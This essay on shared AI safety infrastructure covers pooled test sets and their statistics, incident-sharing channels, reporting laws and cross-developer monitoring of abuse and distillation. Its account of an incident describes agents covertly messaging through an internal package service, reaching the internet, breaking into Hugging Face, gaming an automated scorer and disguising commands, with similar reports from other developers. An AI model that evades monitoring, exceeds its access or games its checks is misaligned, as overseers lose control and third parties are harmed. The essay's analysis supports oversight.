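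About two months is a long pause when developers release new models so often. If AISI had been the only facility able to run such tests, nobody could have run them in August or September, which is a good reason to keep a second facility even if it costs more. Public ownership also has limits. AISI can't legally compel a company to provide a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so a developer that finds the institute's new rules too strict could stop cooperating.

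### What common questions add

The precision that developers gain by sharing test questions is easy to calculate. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If ten developers each write 100 questions and use only their own, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Pooling the questions into a common set of 1,000 reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

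Comparisons between models are less precise. If two scores each have a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the models have to be about 14 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 shared questions, a gap of 4 or 5 points is enough, and often a smaller one, because both models face the same hard questions. For example, if two models score about the same overall but differ on 200 of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is only about 1.4 points.

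Extra questions would not make separate sets comparable, since one developer's may simply be easier than another's.

Ten developers could pool their 1,000 test questions and run them all on their own machines, but they could then also train on the questions, so an outside party must still hold any set that is meant to stay secret.

The same statistical problem is worse for cyber ranges, because runs are slow and expensive. AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 would give a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. If a second laboratory ran the same range under the same conditions, the two could combine their results.

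### How a test set wears out

A secret test set becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody leaks a question. Each score gives the developer a little information about the questions. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the model to the quirks of that set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* with data whose right answers were random, so no method could truly do better than 50%. They simulated an analyst who used the held-out data to choose which variables to rely on. The resulting classifier scored more than 60% on the held-out data but about 50% on new data.

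Repeated testing on the same questions can distort scores more when a developer uses earlier scores to adjust later versions. If a developer fixes k versions of a model in advance and tests them all on n questions, the largest error due to chance grows roughly as √(ln k/n). If the developer can adapt each version to the previous scores, the error can grow as √(k/n) in the worst case. With 100 versions and 1,000 questions, and ignoring constants, the error is about 7 percentage points for fixed versions and, in the worst case, 32 for adapted ones.

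Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the operator reveals as little as possible. The operator compares the scores on the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, the analyst sees only the training score and learns almost nothing new. If they differ, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the operator needs new data. The operator of an AI test could use cruder methods, such as limiting attempts, rounding scores and regularly replacing questions.

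Sharing a test set therefore wears it out faster. If ten developers make ten attempts each, the set is used 100 times, and someone has to ration those attempts and pay for new questions. In practice, the wear may be much less than the worst case. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the team attributed the drop mainly to harder images, not overuse of the old test. Still, a company with a product to sell has a stronger motive to tune for a particular score than most researchers who used that benchmark had.

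### Unequal numbers of attempts

A common test can also be unfair if developers get different numbers of attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking for which visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The paper found that the Arena's operators let a few developers test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received about 30%.

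Extra attempts can give a developer a large advantage even if it learns nothing from them. If a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.2 points above the true level. A competitor that submits one version to the same test, under the same scoring rule, gets no such advantage.

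The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures. They argued that a developer who submits fewer models than another has not been treated unfairly, and that the ranking shows only models that developers have released. They rejected the idea of publishing scores for unreleased models, but said they would change how the Arena chooses which models visitors see. (Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the ranking.)

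Singh and colleagues also wanted a public limit on how many private versions each developer can have, and a ban on withdrawing scores after submission. Both rules would restrict the developers with the most attempts, and those developers can take their models elsewhere. An operator that needs the best-known models in its ranking may therefore find it hard to impose the rules alone.

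## Incident-sharing channels

Incident-sharing channels depend on what developers choose to contribute even more than tests do. Outsiders can often rerun a test, but when a model escapes a sandbox without doing visible damage, its developer may be the only one who knows.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing, formal incident reporting, and incident response. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, often quickly and usually under the affected developer's lead. A rule that helps one activity can harm another. The Forum expects that companies would tell competitors less about near misses if doing so also created a duty to tell a regulator. Very short reporting deadlines can also backfire, because companies then have to explain an incident before they understand it.

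### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Before that, the Forum had a more modest role, helping notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published jailbreaks or OpenAI published reports on malicious users, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

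The agreement has three categories. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and methods for doing so. Capabilities of concern include hacking, acting autonomously and helping to make biological weapons.

Recipients may use shared information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. Most of the material is technical, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* allows it to include user prompts, model outputs and timestamps connected with suspected misuse. Members must keep this data confidential.

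*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum clarified some of them in February 2026, reporting that members had exchanged safety protocols besides the jailbreak repositories. It had also used shared information to write guidance and build test datasets on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither account gives the number of reports, how long warnings took to arrive, or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it, so outsiders can't tell how much the channel is used.

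It is also unclear how well the three categories fit accidents during testing. A model that breaks out of a sandbox has probably shown a capability of concern, but a technician who leaves a test machine connected to the internet has revealed a weakness in the test environment, which is harder to categorize.

### What pooling adds

A developer that sees a strange failure once can reasonably put it down to bad luck. A second case suggests a pattern. Suppose each of five developers meets a certain type of failure 0.4 times a year on average (an invented figure). If the failures come at random, the chance of at least two in a year is

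P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

where λ is the expected number of cases. For one developer, λ is 0.4 and the chance is 6%. If all five pool their reports, λ is 2 and the chance is 59%. Put another way, a lone developer waits five years on average for its second case, while the pool waits one year.

The calculation assumes that all five developers have the same failure rate, that their failures are independent, and that they notice and report every case. It also assumes that someone recognises when two reports describe the same type of failure. If developers report only half their cases, the chance that two cases reach the pool falls to 26%, about the same as the 27% chance that at least one of the five would see two cases on its own. When developers share a vendor, as in the Irregular break-ins, their failures happen together, so the pool is useful mainly for revealing the common cause.

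By the earlier definition, a channel for rare failures is highly indivisible. We can measure its value as the expected number of developers who learn of the pattern within a year. That number is 3.0 with one pool and 0.3 with five separate records, so splitting the pool destroys about 90% of the value. If the failure were common enough for each developer to meet it four times a year, each would have a 91% chance of seeing the pattern in its own records, and splitting the pool would destroy only 9% of the value.

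### Why developers hold back

Writing up a failure takes staff time. It may also give a plaintiff evidence, embarrass the company and help a competitor avoid the same mistake. Economists studied these incentives in computer security long before AI developers had their own channel for sharing incidents.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, a 2003 paper by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, models free-riding. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and benefits from other firms' spending when they share information. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two firms each want 12 units of protection and no more. Without sharing, each buys 12. If each shares half of what it learns, each needs to buy only 8, because 8 + ½ × 8 = 12. If one firm then stops sharing while the other continues, the first gets 6 units free and buys only 6, and the second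 gets nothing and has to buy 12.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A spends 8, B spends 8 | A spends 12, B spends 6 |
| **A withholds** | A spends 6, B spends 12 | A spends 12, B spends 12 |

B never loses by withholding, whatever A does, and gains by withholding if sharing takes any effort. The same is true of A, so both withhold and spend 12 when 8 would have been enough.

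In this version, a working channel saves the firms money but makes nobody safer, because protection stays at 12 with or without it. In the full model, sharing can raise or lower security, and Gordon and his colleagues derive the conditions for each result. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a firm deciding how much protection it wants counts its own losses, and many of the losses from an escaped model fall on other people.

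Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They model two firms that sell competing products, choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Better security attracts customers, but shared information can leak and damage the firm that provided it. In equilibrium, sharing and investment reinforce each other. Sharing is more valuable when the products are close substitutes, because higher demand relieves some of the pressure to cut prices. It also benefits large firms more than small ones.

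That result suggests that a few large developers selling similar chatbots should be keen to share. The two models differ largely because only the second includes customers, who reward security. I expect AI customers to reward it only weakly when the victim is someone else.

 

Neither model includes a regulator, a victim who is not a customer, or a report that would help its reader build a stronger product. For example, an account of how AI agents divided up an attack is useful for safety, but it may also help a competitor build agents that cooperate better.

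Rival companies cooperate when disclosure does them little harm. In June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined Akrites, a shared effort to fix and disclose flaws in open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). Those flaws are mostly in other people's code, so a company that reports one rarely has to admit a failure of its own.

A deposit is one way to make withholding more expensive. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay upfront when they join a reporting scheme and get the money back in stages if they take part in good faith. In the example above, withholding saves a firm at most 2 units, so the threat of losing a slightly larger deposit would be enough to deter it, provided somebody would find out that the firm was withholding.

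### The Hugging Face attack

The problems began two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in which agents that were supposed to work alone used Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, as a message board where they left notes for one another. On 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed agents doing both in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests, but agents had set up another board by 8 July.

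The test that led to the attack, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the stuck agents looked for outside help. They found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and on 11 July they used these along with previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

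Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with the help of AI tools that sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. The company publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and informed law enforcement, still without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed the connection on 21 July.

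A channel between developers could not have passed on a warning that OpenAI's leaders had missed. The Forum's channel would not have carried Hugging Face's report either, because Hugging Face is not a member. Still, the weeks of silence may have mattered. In late July, agents at Britain's AI Security Institute left public messages for one another, two months after OpenAI's team first saw similar behaviour. With a warning, the institute might have isolated its runs sooner, although it would have had to take one odd observation from another organisation's training run very seriously.

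At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

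METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The scope also excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs. METR worried that a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting investigators. It acknowledged that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

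METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The investigations could take months.

### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

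Most of the threshold concerns physical or catastrophic harm. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, as does tampering with or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if that causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes such risks as ones that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far more harm than occurred at Hugging Face.

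The remaining category is less clear-cut. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as exempt, but ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, not whether they falsify records. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR published its finding that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The state could still reasonably conclude that small-scale attempts to fool a scorer did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

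According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, California legislators weakened a provision on hacking so that companies would have to report it only when it caused physical harm, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm. The reports California does require go to the state, not to the public or other developers.

In the EU case, by contrast, OpenAI did notify the European authorities. However, GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons across the industry. The developers most likely to repeat a failure may therefore not hear about it, even when a regulator has.

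GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations. Each addresses a weakness that the Hugging Face attack makes easy to see.

| GovAI's recommendation | Related fact from the attack |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | An agent reached the internet more than six weeks before the break-in |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved |
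| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR needed OpenAI's invitation and accepted its limits |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their source | Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Rebuilding Artifactory erased the first message board |
| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure |
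| Require repair plans, check that developers carry them out, and share lessons | OpenAI published its lessons voluntarily |

The Frontier Model Forum would probably object to the first recommendation. It thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that broad legal duties would bury serious cases under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. The Forum's members have a stake in this because they would have to file the reports, but the concern about volume is legitimate. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the dispute. A voluntary channel had existed for over a year, and OpenAI's published account mentions no warning through it. But a legal duty might not have produced a report in May either, because the people who would have had to file it didn't understand what had happened.

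### Defining an incident

Pooled incident reports are of little use if contributors call the same event by different names. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. It defines a "Super Intelligence control incident" ("Super Intelligence" being the US administration's name for all AI) as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not outsiders are affected. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

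By the federal definition, the agent that reached the internet on 26 May had probably already caused an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) instead defines incidents by their effects, and counts an event that could have caused harm but did not as a near miss. The same event would therefore be a near miss if it did no harm. The federal definition is more useful for early warning because people can apply it before they know how much damage an agent has done.

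The agencies also want developers to score the severity of incidents, rehearse their responses and set up ways for outsiders to report problems. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All of these practices are voluntary. A reporting channel would have helped Hugging Face only once it knew which developer to contact.

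### Channels with wider membership

Independent researchers often find flaws that affect several companies, and they may not know whom to tell. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a Disclosure Coordination Center. A researcher would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. The center would send the report to everyone affected, including companies that build products on the model. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules.

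This would fill a gap, because a researcher who tells only one company about a shared flaw leaves the others exposed. It would help less with failures inside a developer's own test environment, which outside researchers cannot see. Those failures can also be hard to reproduce or repair. One security specialist told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had.

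The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations that Nvidia launched in July, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. SAFE would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, tell affected organisations promptly, and turn the lessons into tests and guidance that anyone could reuse. Its draft rules call for independent governance, with no single vendor able to control the findings. Techzine reports that the alliance is moving to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, so that Nvidia no longer steers it.

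SAFE's design is closer to collective governance than the Forum's, because SAFE would represent many kinds of organisation that depend on AI. But the alliance launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*), whose incidents everyone else most wanted to learn from.

Two channels that don't exchange reports would lose much of the benefit of pooling. If three of the five developers in the earlier example used one channel and two used the other, the chance of seeing a second case would be 34% in the first channel and 19% in the second. The expected number of developers who learn of the pattern would fall from 3.0 to 1.4. The channels could avoid this without merging if they passed reports to each other in a common format. The Forum has said it wants its channel to work with others.

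### The aviation comparison

American aviation once had the same problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System.

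Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts remove identifying details, alert the responsible organisations to hazards and put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Pilots who report within ten days can also avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they meet conditions such as a clean record for the previous five years. NASA receives on the order of 100,000 reports a year.

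AI developers could copy aviation's separation between the body that receives incident reports and the one that punishes, but anonymity would be much harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name and flight number usually hides who made a mistake. With only half a dozen leading AI developers, a reader could often guess the company from the model's abilities or the design of the test.

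The incentives also differ, because a pilot who ignores a hazard may die of it, whereas an AI developer may be unharmed by an attack on someone else's servers. NASA takes reports from individuals, who can report a hazard that their employer would prefer to keep quiet, while the Forum's channel connects companies. An AI incident-reporting system modelled on NASA's would need to accept reports from employees and protect them from retaliation, as well as protecting their employers from fines.

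Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. For serious accidents, American aviation relies on compulsory investigations by a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board. Combining voluntary reports with compulsory investigations might settle part of the dispute between GovAI and the Forum. Governments could require investigations of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and let developers report near misses in confidence to a body that can't penalise them. Victims would then lose little from legal protection, because it would mostly cover events that harmed nobody.

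### Publishing or restricting reports

Public disclosure did more to bring incidents to light in July 2026 than any members-only channel is known to have done. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that search revealed the Irregular break-ins. Admitting a failure is also less embarrassing when a competitor has just done it, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies then disclosed incidents of their own.

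On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls from outside the company for details of the incident. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release them for others in the industry to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure.

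Some delay was justified because the agents had found unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software, and a complete description would have helped attackers exploit those flaws before engineers fixed them. OpenAI privately told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about one of the flaws in early July. This reason for secrecy usually ends within weeks, and it never applied to the broader lessons. Telling other developers that impossible tasks encourage agents to cheat, or that agents can use a package service to exchange messages, helps defenders far more than attackers.

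Jailbreaks are a harder case because developers often can't fix them completely. A published collection could remain useful to attackers for as long as people use the affected models, so the Forum has good reason to restrict access to its repositories. Near-miss reports also need confidentiality, because companies may not submit them otherwise.

A channel can publish statistics about its reports while keeping their contents, such as jailbreaks, confidential. The Forum, for example, could disclose how many warnings its members sent each quarter, of what types, and how long the recipients took to act. Outsiders could then judge whether the channel works, but only someone independent with access to the developers' own records could check whether members were withholding their worst failures.

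## Monitoring infrastructure

Developers can report only the abuse and failures they notice, so an incident-sharing channel is of little use without monitoring. The term "monitoring" covers developers watching their users for misuse, developers watching their own AI agents for misbehaviour, and outsiders watching the developers.

| Who watches whom | What data flows | Who sees it | Shared system in late 2026 |
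|---|---|---|---|
| Developers watch users | Prompts, answers, account details | The developer's staff, who pass on selected findings | Partly exists, mainly against model copying |
| Developers watch their own agents | Agents' reasoning, commands, network traffic | The developer's staff and any evaluators it invites | Proposed |
| Outsiders watch developers | Internal models, logs, safety documents | Invited evaluators and some regulators | One four-week pilot, by METR |

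Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests before release can't establish everything a model can do, because users make models more capable afterwards by giving them more computing time, better tools or restricted data. In one of their examples, a small open-weight model matched larger reasoning models with a technique that uses more computing time on each question. Developers can't test every combination of model, computing time, tools and data in advance, which makes monitoring more important.

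### Pooling signs of abuse

A developer sees what its own users ask but little of what they do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over about eight months, including hacking, scams and the surveillance of dissidents. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", a judgment it made itself.

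The best-documented case of developers pooling monitoring information concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy a model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information about unauthorized distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

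In a joint advisory on distillation, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn that copiers deliberately spread their activity over several providers so that no single provider detects it. The agencies want wider sharing and recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to models. They list Grok as one of the targets, but its developer is not among the six Forum members that the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), named in testimony to Congress.

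Copying a model creates a safety risk because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. It also reduces the original developer's sales, which probably helps explain why rivals cooperate against it. They have less to gain from warning one another about users who might harm third parties, although the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers those warnings too.

Developers that act alone against copying may also push the copiers onto one another. According to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI now closes whole networks of linked accounts, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarises a report that Chinese developers were copying Google's newest models after OpenAI and Anthropic had cracked down. The timing suggests that some of the copiers moved to Google,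 though they may have been targeting it all along.

### The gain from a common count

Suppose an operator sends 60 suspicious requests, spread evenly over six developers, and each developer investigates once it receives 25. Each receives only 10, so none investigates, though anyone with the combined records would see all 60. An operator who knew the threshold could send 24 requests to each developer, 144 in all, without triggering an investigation. If the developers pooled their counts and kept the same threshold, that operator could send only 24 in total.

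Two pools of three developers would be enough to catch this operator, because each pool would receive 30 requests, enough to trigger an investigation. With three pools of two, each would receive only 20, too few to trigger one. How far the records can be split between pools therefore depends on how widely the operator spreads the work.

The calculation assumes that someone knows the six accounts belong to the same operator, which is hard to establish. In the campaigns Anthropic described, each account had on average fewer than 700 exchanges, so even one developer had to link thousands of accounts before it could see the campaigns' full extent. To link accounts across companies, developers would have to compare details of their users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Honest people also use several developers' models, and their odd-looking requests would add up too. A pool would therefore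 need a threshold higher than 25, though a threshold of 50 would still catch the operator.

### The cost of a common blacklist

Now suppose each of six developers wrongly flags 1% of innocent users, independently of the others, and any flag excludes a user everywhere. The share of innocent users excluded is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

If each developer acted only on its own flags, nearly all of these people would lose one service and keep the other five.

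A pool could require two flags before it excludes anyone. Suppose there are a million users, 100 of them abusers, and each developer independently catches an abuser half the time.

| Rule | Abusers excluded everywhere | Innocent users excluded everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts on its own flags | 2 | Almost none |
| One flag is enough | 98 | 58,500 |
| Two flags are needed | 89 | 1,460 |

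Requiring a second flag lets nine more abusers through but spares about 57,000 innocent people from exclusion. The rule still excludes 16 innocent people for every abuser, because abusers are rare.

In practice, developers' mistakes are not independent. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on distillation acknowledges that every copying method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. Research that looks like copying to one developer will probably look like copying to the next. If the developers all make exactly the same mistakes, the one-flag rule excludes 1% of innocent users instead of 5.9%, but the two-flag rule also excludes 1%, so requiring a second flag gives innocent users no extra protection.

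Developers may also disagree about what counts as proof. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an operation that had begun by early July. OpenAI blamed part of it on people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold its evidence, but a developer that received the same accusation through a shared feed would have to decide whether to ban someone on a competitor's word.

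### A shared database of fingerprints

The closest precedent for shared AI monitoring is the system social media companies have used to pool signals for about a decade. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that began in 2017 with four member companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. A hash is a number that software computes from an image, video or document, and nobody can turn it back into the original. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match versions that look similar.

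GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how members share hashes of terrorist material. When a member finds such material on its platform, it computes a hash, and if the material fits GIFCT's criteria, the hash goes into the database with labels describing the material. Another member's software computes hashes of what its own users upload and checks them against the database. Matches go to human review, and the second company then applies its own rules, so adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's platform. The companies share no user data, and GIFCT says governments have no access.

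Members therefore decide most of what enters the database, within common criteria, although GIFCT's staff can also add hashes. At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT (2021) explained that the founding companies had limited the criteria to find common ground, and that the attackers' manifestos that inspired later massacres did not qualify. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019, after the mosque shootings in Christchurch, and later added manifestos, branded propaganda and web links. GIFCT says it expanded the criteria partly to correct the counterterrorism field's bias towards Islamist groups, which keeping the original list would have preserved, though the additions also look like the gradual expansion that critics of shared blacklists fear.

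At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items. Members had given feedback on only 2% of the hashes. They mostly agreed with the labels, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because members chose which hashes to comment on.

GIFCT has changed how it runs the database several times. GIFCT (2022) announced that its own staff had taken over management from the member companies. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised that during 2025 it would implement outside researchers' recommendations on transparency and accuracy. The board added two elected members, Discord and Twitch. GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) made the database subject to continuing assessment for human rights risks. Membership remains voluntary. In 2025, Anthropic joined and X, a founding member, left.

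According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, staff at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, look at every image before its hash enters the charity's list. Independent reviewers reduce the risk that one company's mistake spreads to the others, but they also make mistakes. In 2008 the foundation listed the cover of a rock album, and internet providers blocked a Wikipedia page that showed it. Most British users also temporarily could not edit Wikipedia.

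### Douek's objection

In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek recounts the album case and criticises arrangements of this kind. She uses "content cartels" to mean agreements between platforms to remove material or people together without adequate oversight. She argues that such a cartel can be as unaccountable as a monopoly.

Part of her objection is that when one platform wrongly labels a video as terrorist material, the others become much more likely to remove it, and the person who posted it can't easily find out who made the decision. In 2020, nobody outside the member companies knew what was in the GIFCT database, and no independent body could audit it.

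Cooperation can also make a decision look better supported than it is. In 2019 Facebook, Twitter and Google removed accounts linked to a Chinese campaign against protesters in Hong Kong. Facebook said it had acted on a tip from Twitter, and Google described its removals as consistent with what the other two had announced. Twitter's removals turned out to include innocent accounts. A rule that requires flags from two developers has the same weakness, since the second might flag someone mainly because the first did.

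Douek also thinks large companies end up setting the rules for small ones, and that identical decisions falsely suggest that the companies agreed independently. She singles out "glorification of terrorist acts" as a notoriously vague category. By GIFCT's latest count, about three-quarters of its behavioural labels fall into it.

GIFCT mainly replies that each member decides for itself what to do after a match. Douek accepts that members can do so but doubts that small companies have the staff to check every match. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a discussion summary from the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group, raises the same concern about small platforms. It also reports one participant's view that the human rights risks of not using such tools are probably larger than those of using them, especially for children.

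Douek herself concedes several of the benefits. Extremists expelled from Telegram moved to Riot and then to TamTam, so separate enforcement only relocated them. Sharing can also protect speech. One man in his twenties ran all of JustPaste.it, a site that Islamic State supporters used for propaganda. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but GIFCT helped him find a less drastic response.

She still supports cooperation where material is illegal and fairly easy to define and small companies can't build the tools themselves, as long as someone independent oversees it. Where material is legal and people reasonably disagree about it, she thinks each platform should set its own rule openly and defend it. By this standard, developers have a good case for pooling signs that someone is building a biological weapon. Distillation is a harder case, because developers and researchers also use the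 technique legitimately and the companies judging it compete with the accused.

An AI feed would also contain more sensitive information than the GIFCT database. Anyone with a copy of an image can check whether its hash is wrong. A wrong flag on an account affects a person rather than a particular image, and a second developer may have no way to check it without reading that person's conversations. The Global Network Initiative warns that misidentification becomes more likely as social media companies move from hashes to signals such as usernames. However, someone who loses an AI account can still speak in public, and can run an open-weight model without any developer's permission.

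### Developers watching their own agents

Each developer monitors its own agents, and the incidents of 2026 revealed gaps in this monitoring. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models also broke into outside companies while running without the monitoring used on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a briefing that AI tools for reviewing agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

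Better monitoring inside each company would still miss some failures that involve several companies' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no common authority. Any one organisation has less control in each successive type. In the British institute's tests, agents built on different developers' models left messages for one another. A developer monitoring only its own model would have seen only part of the exchange.

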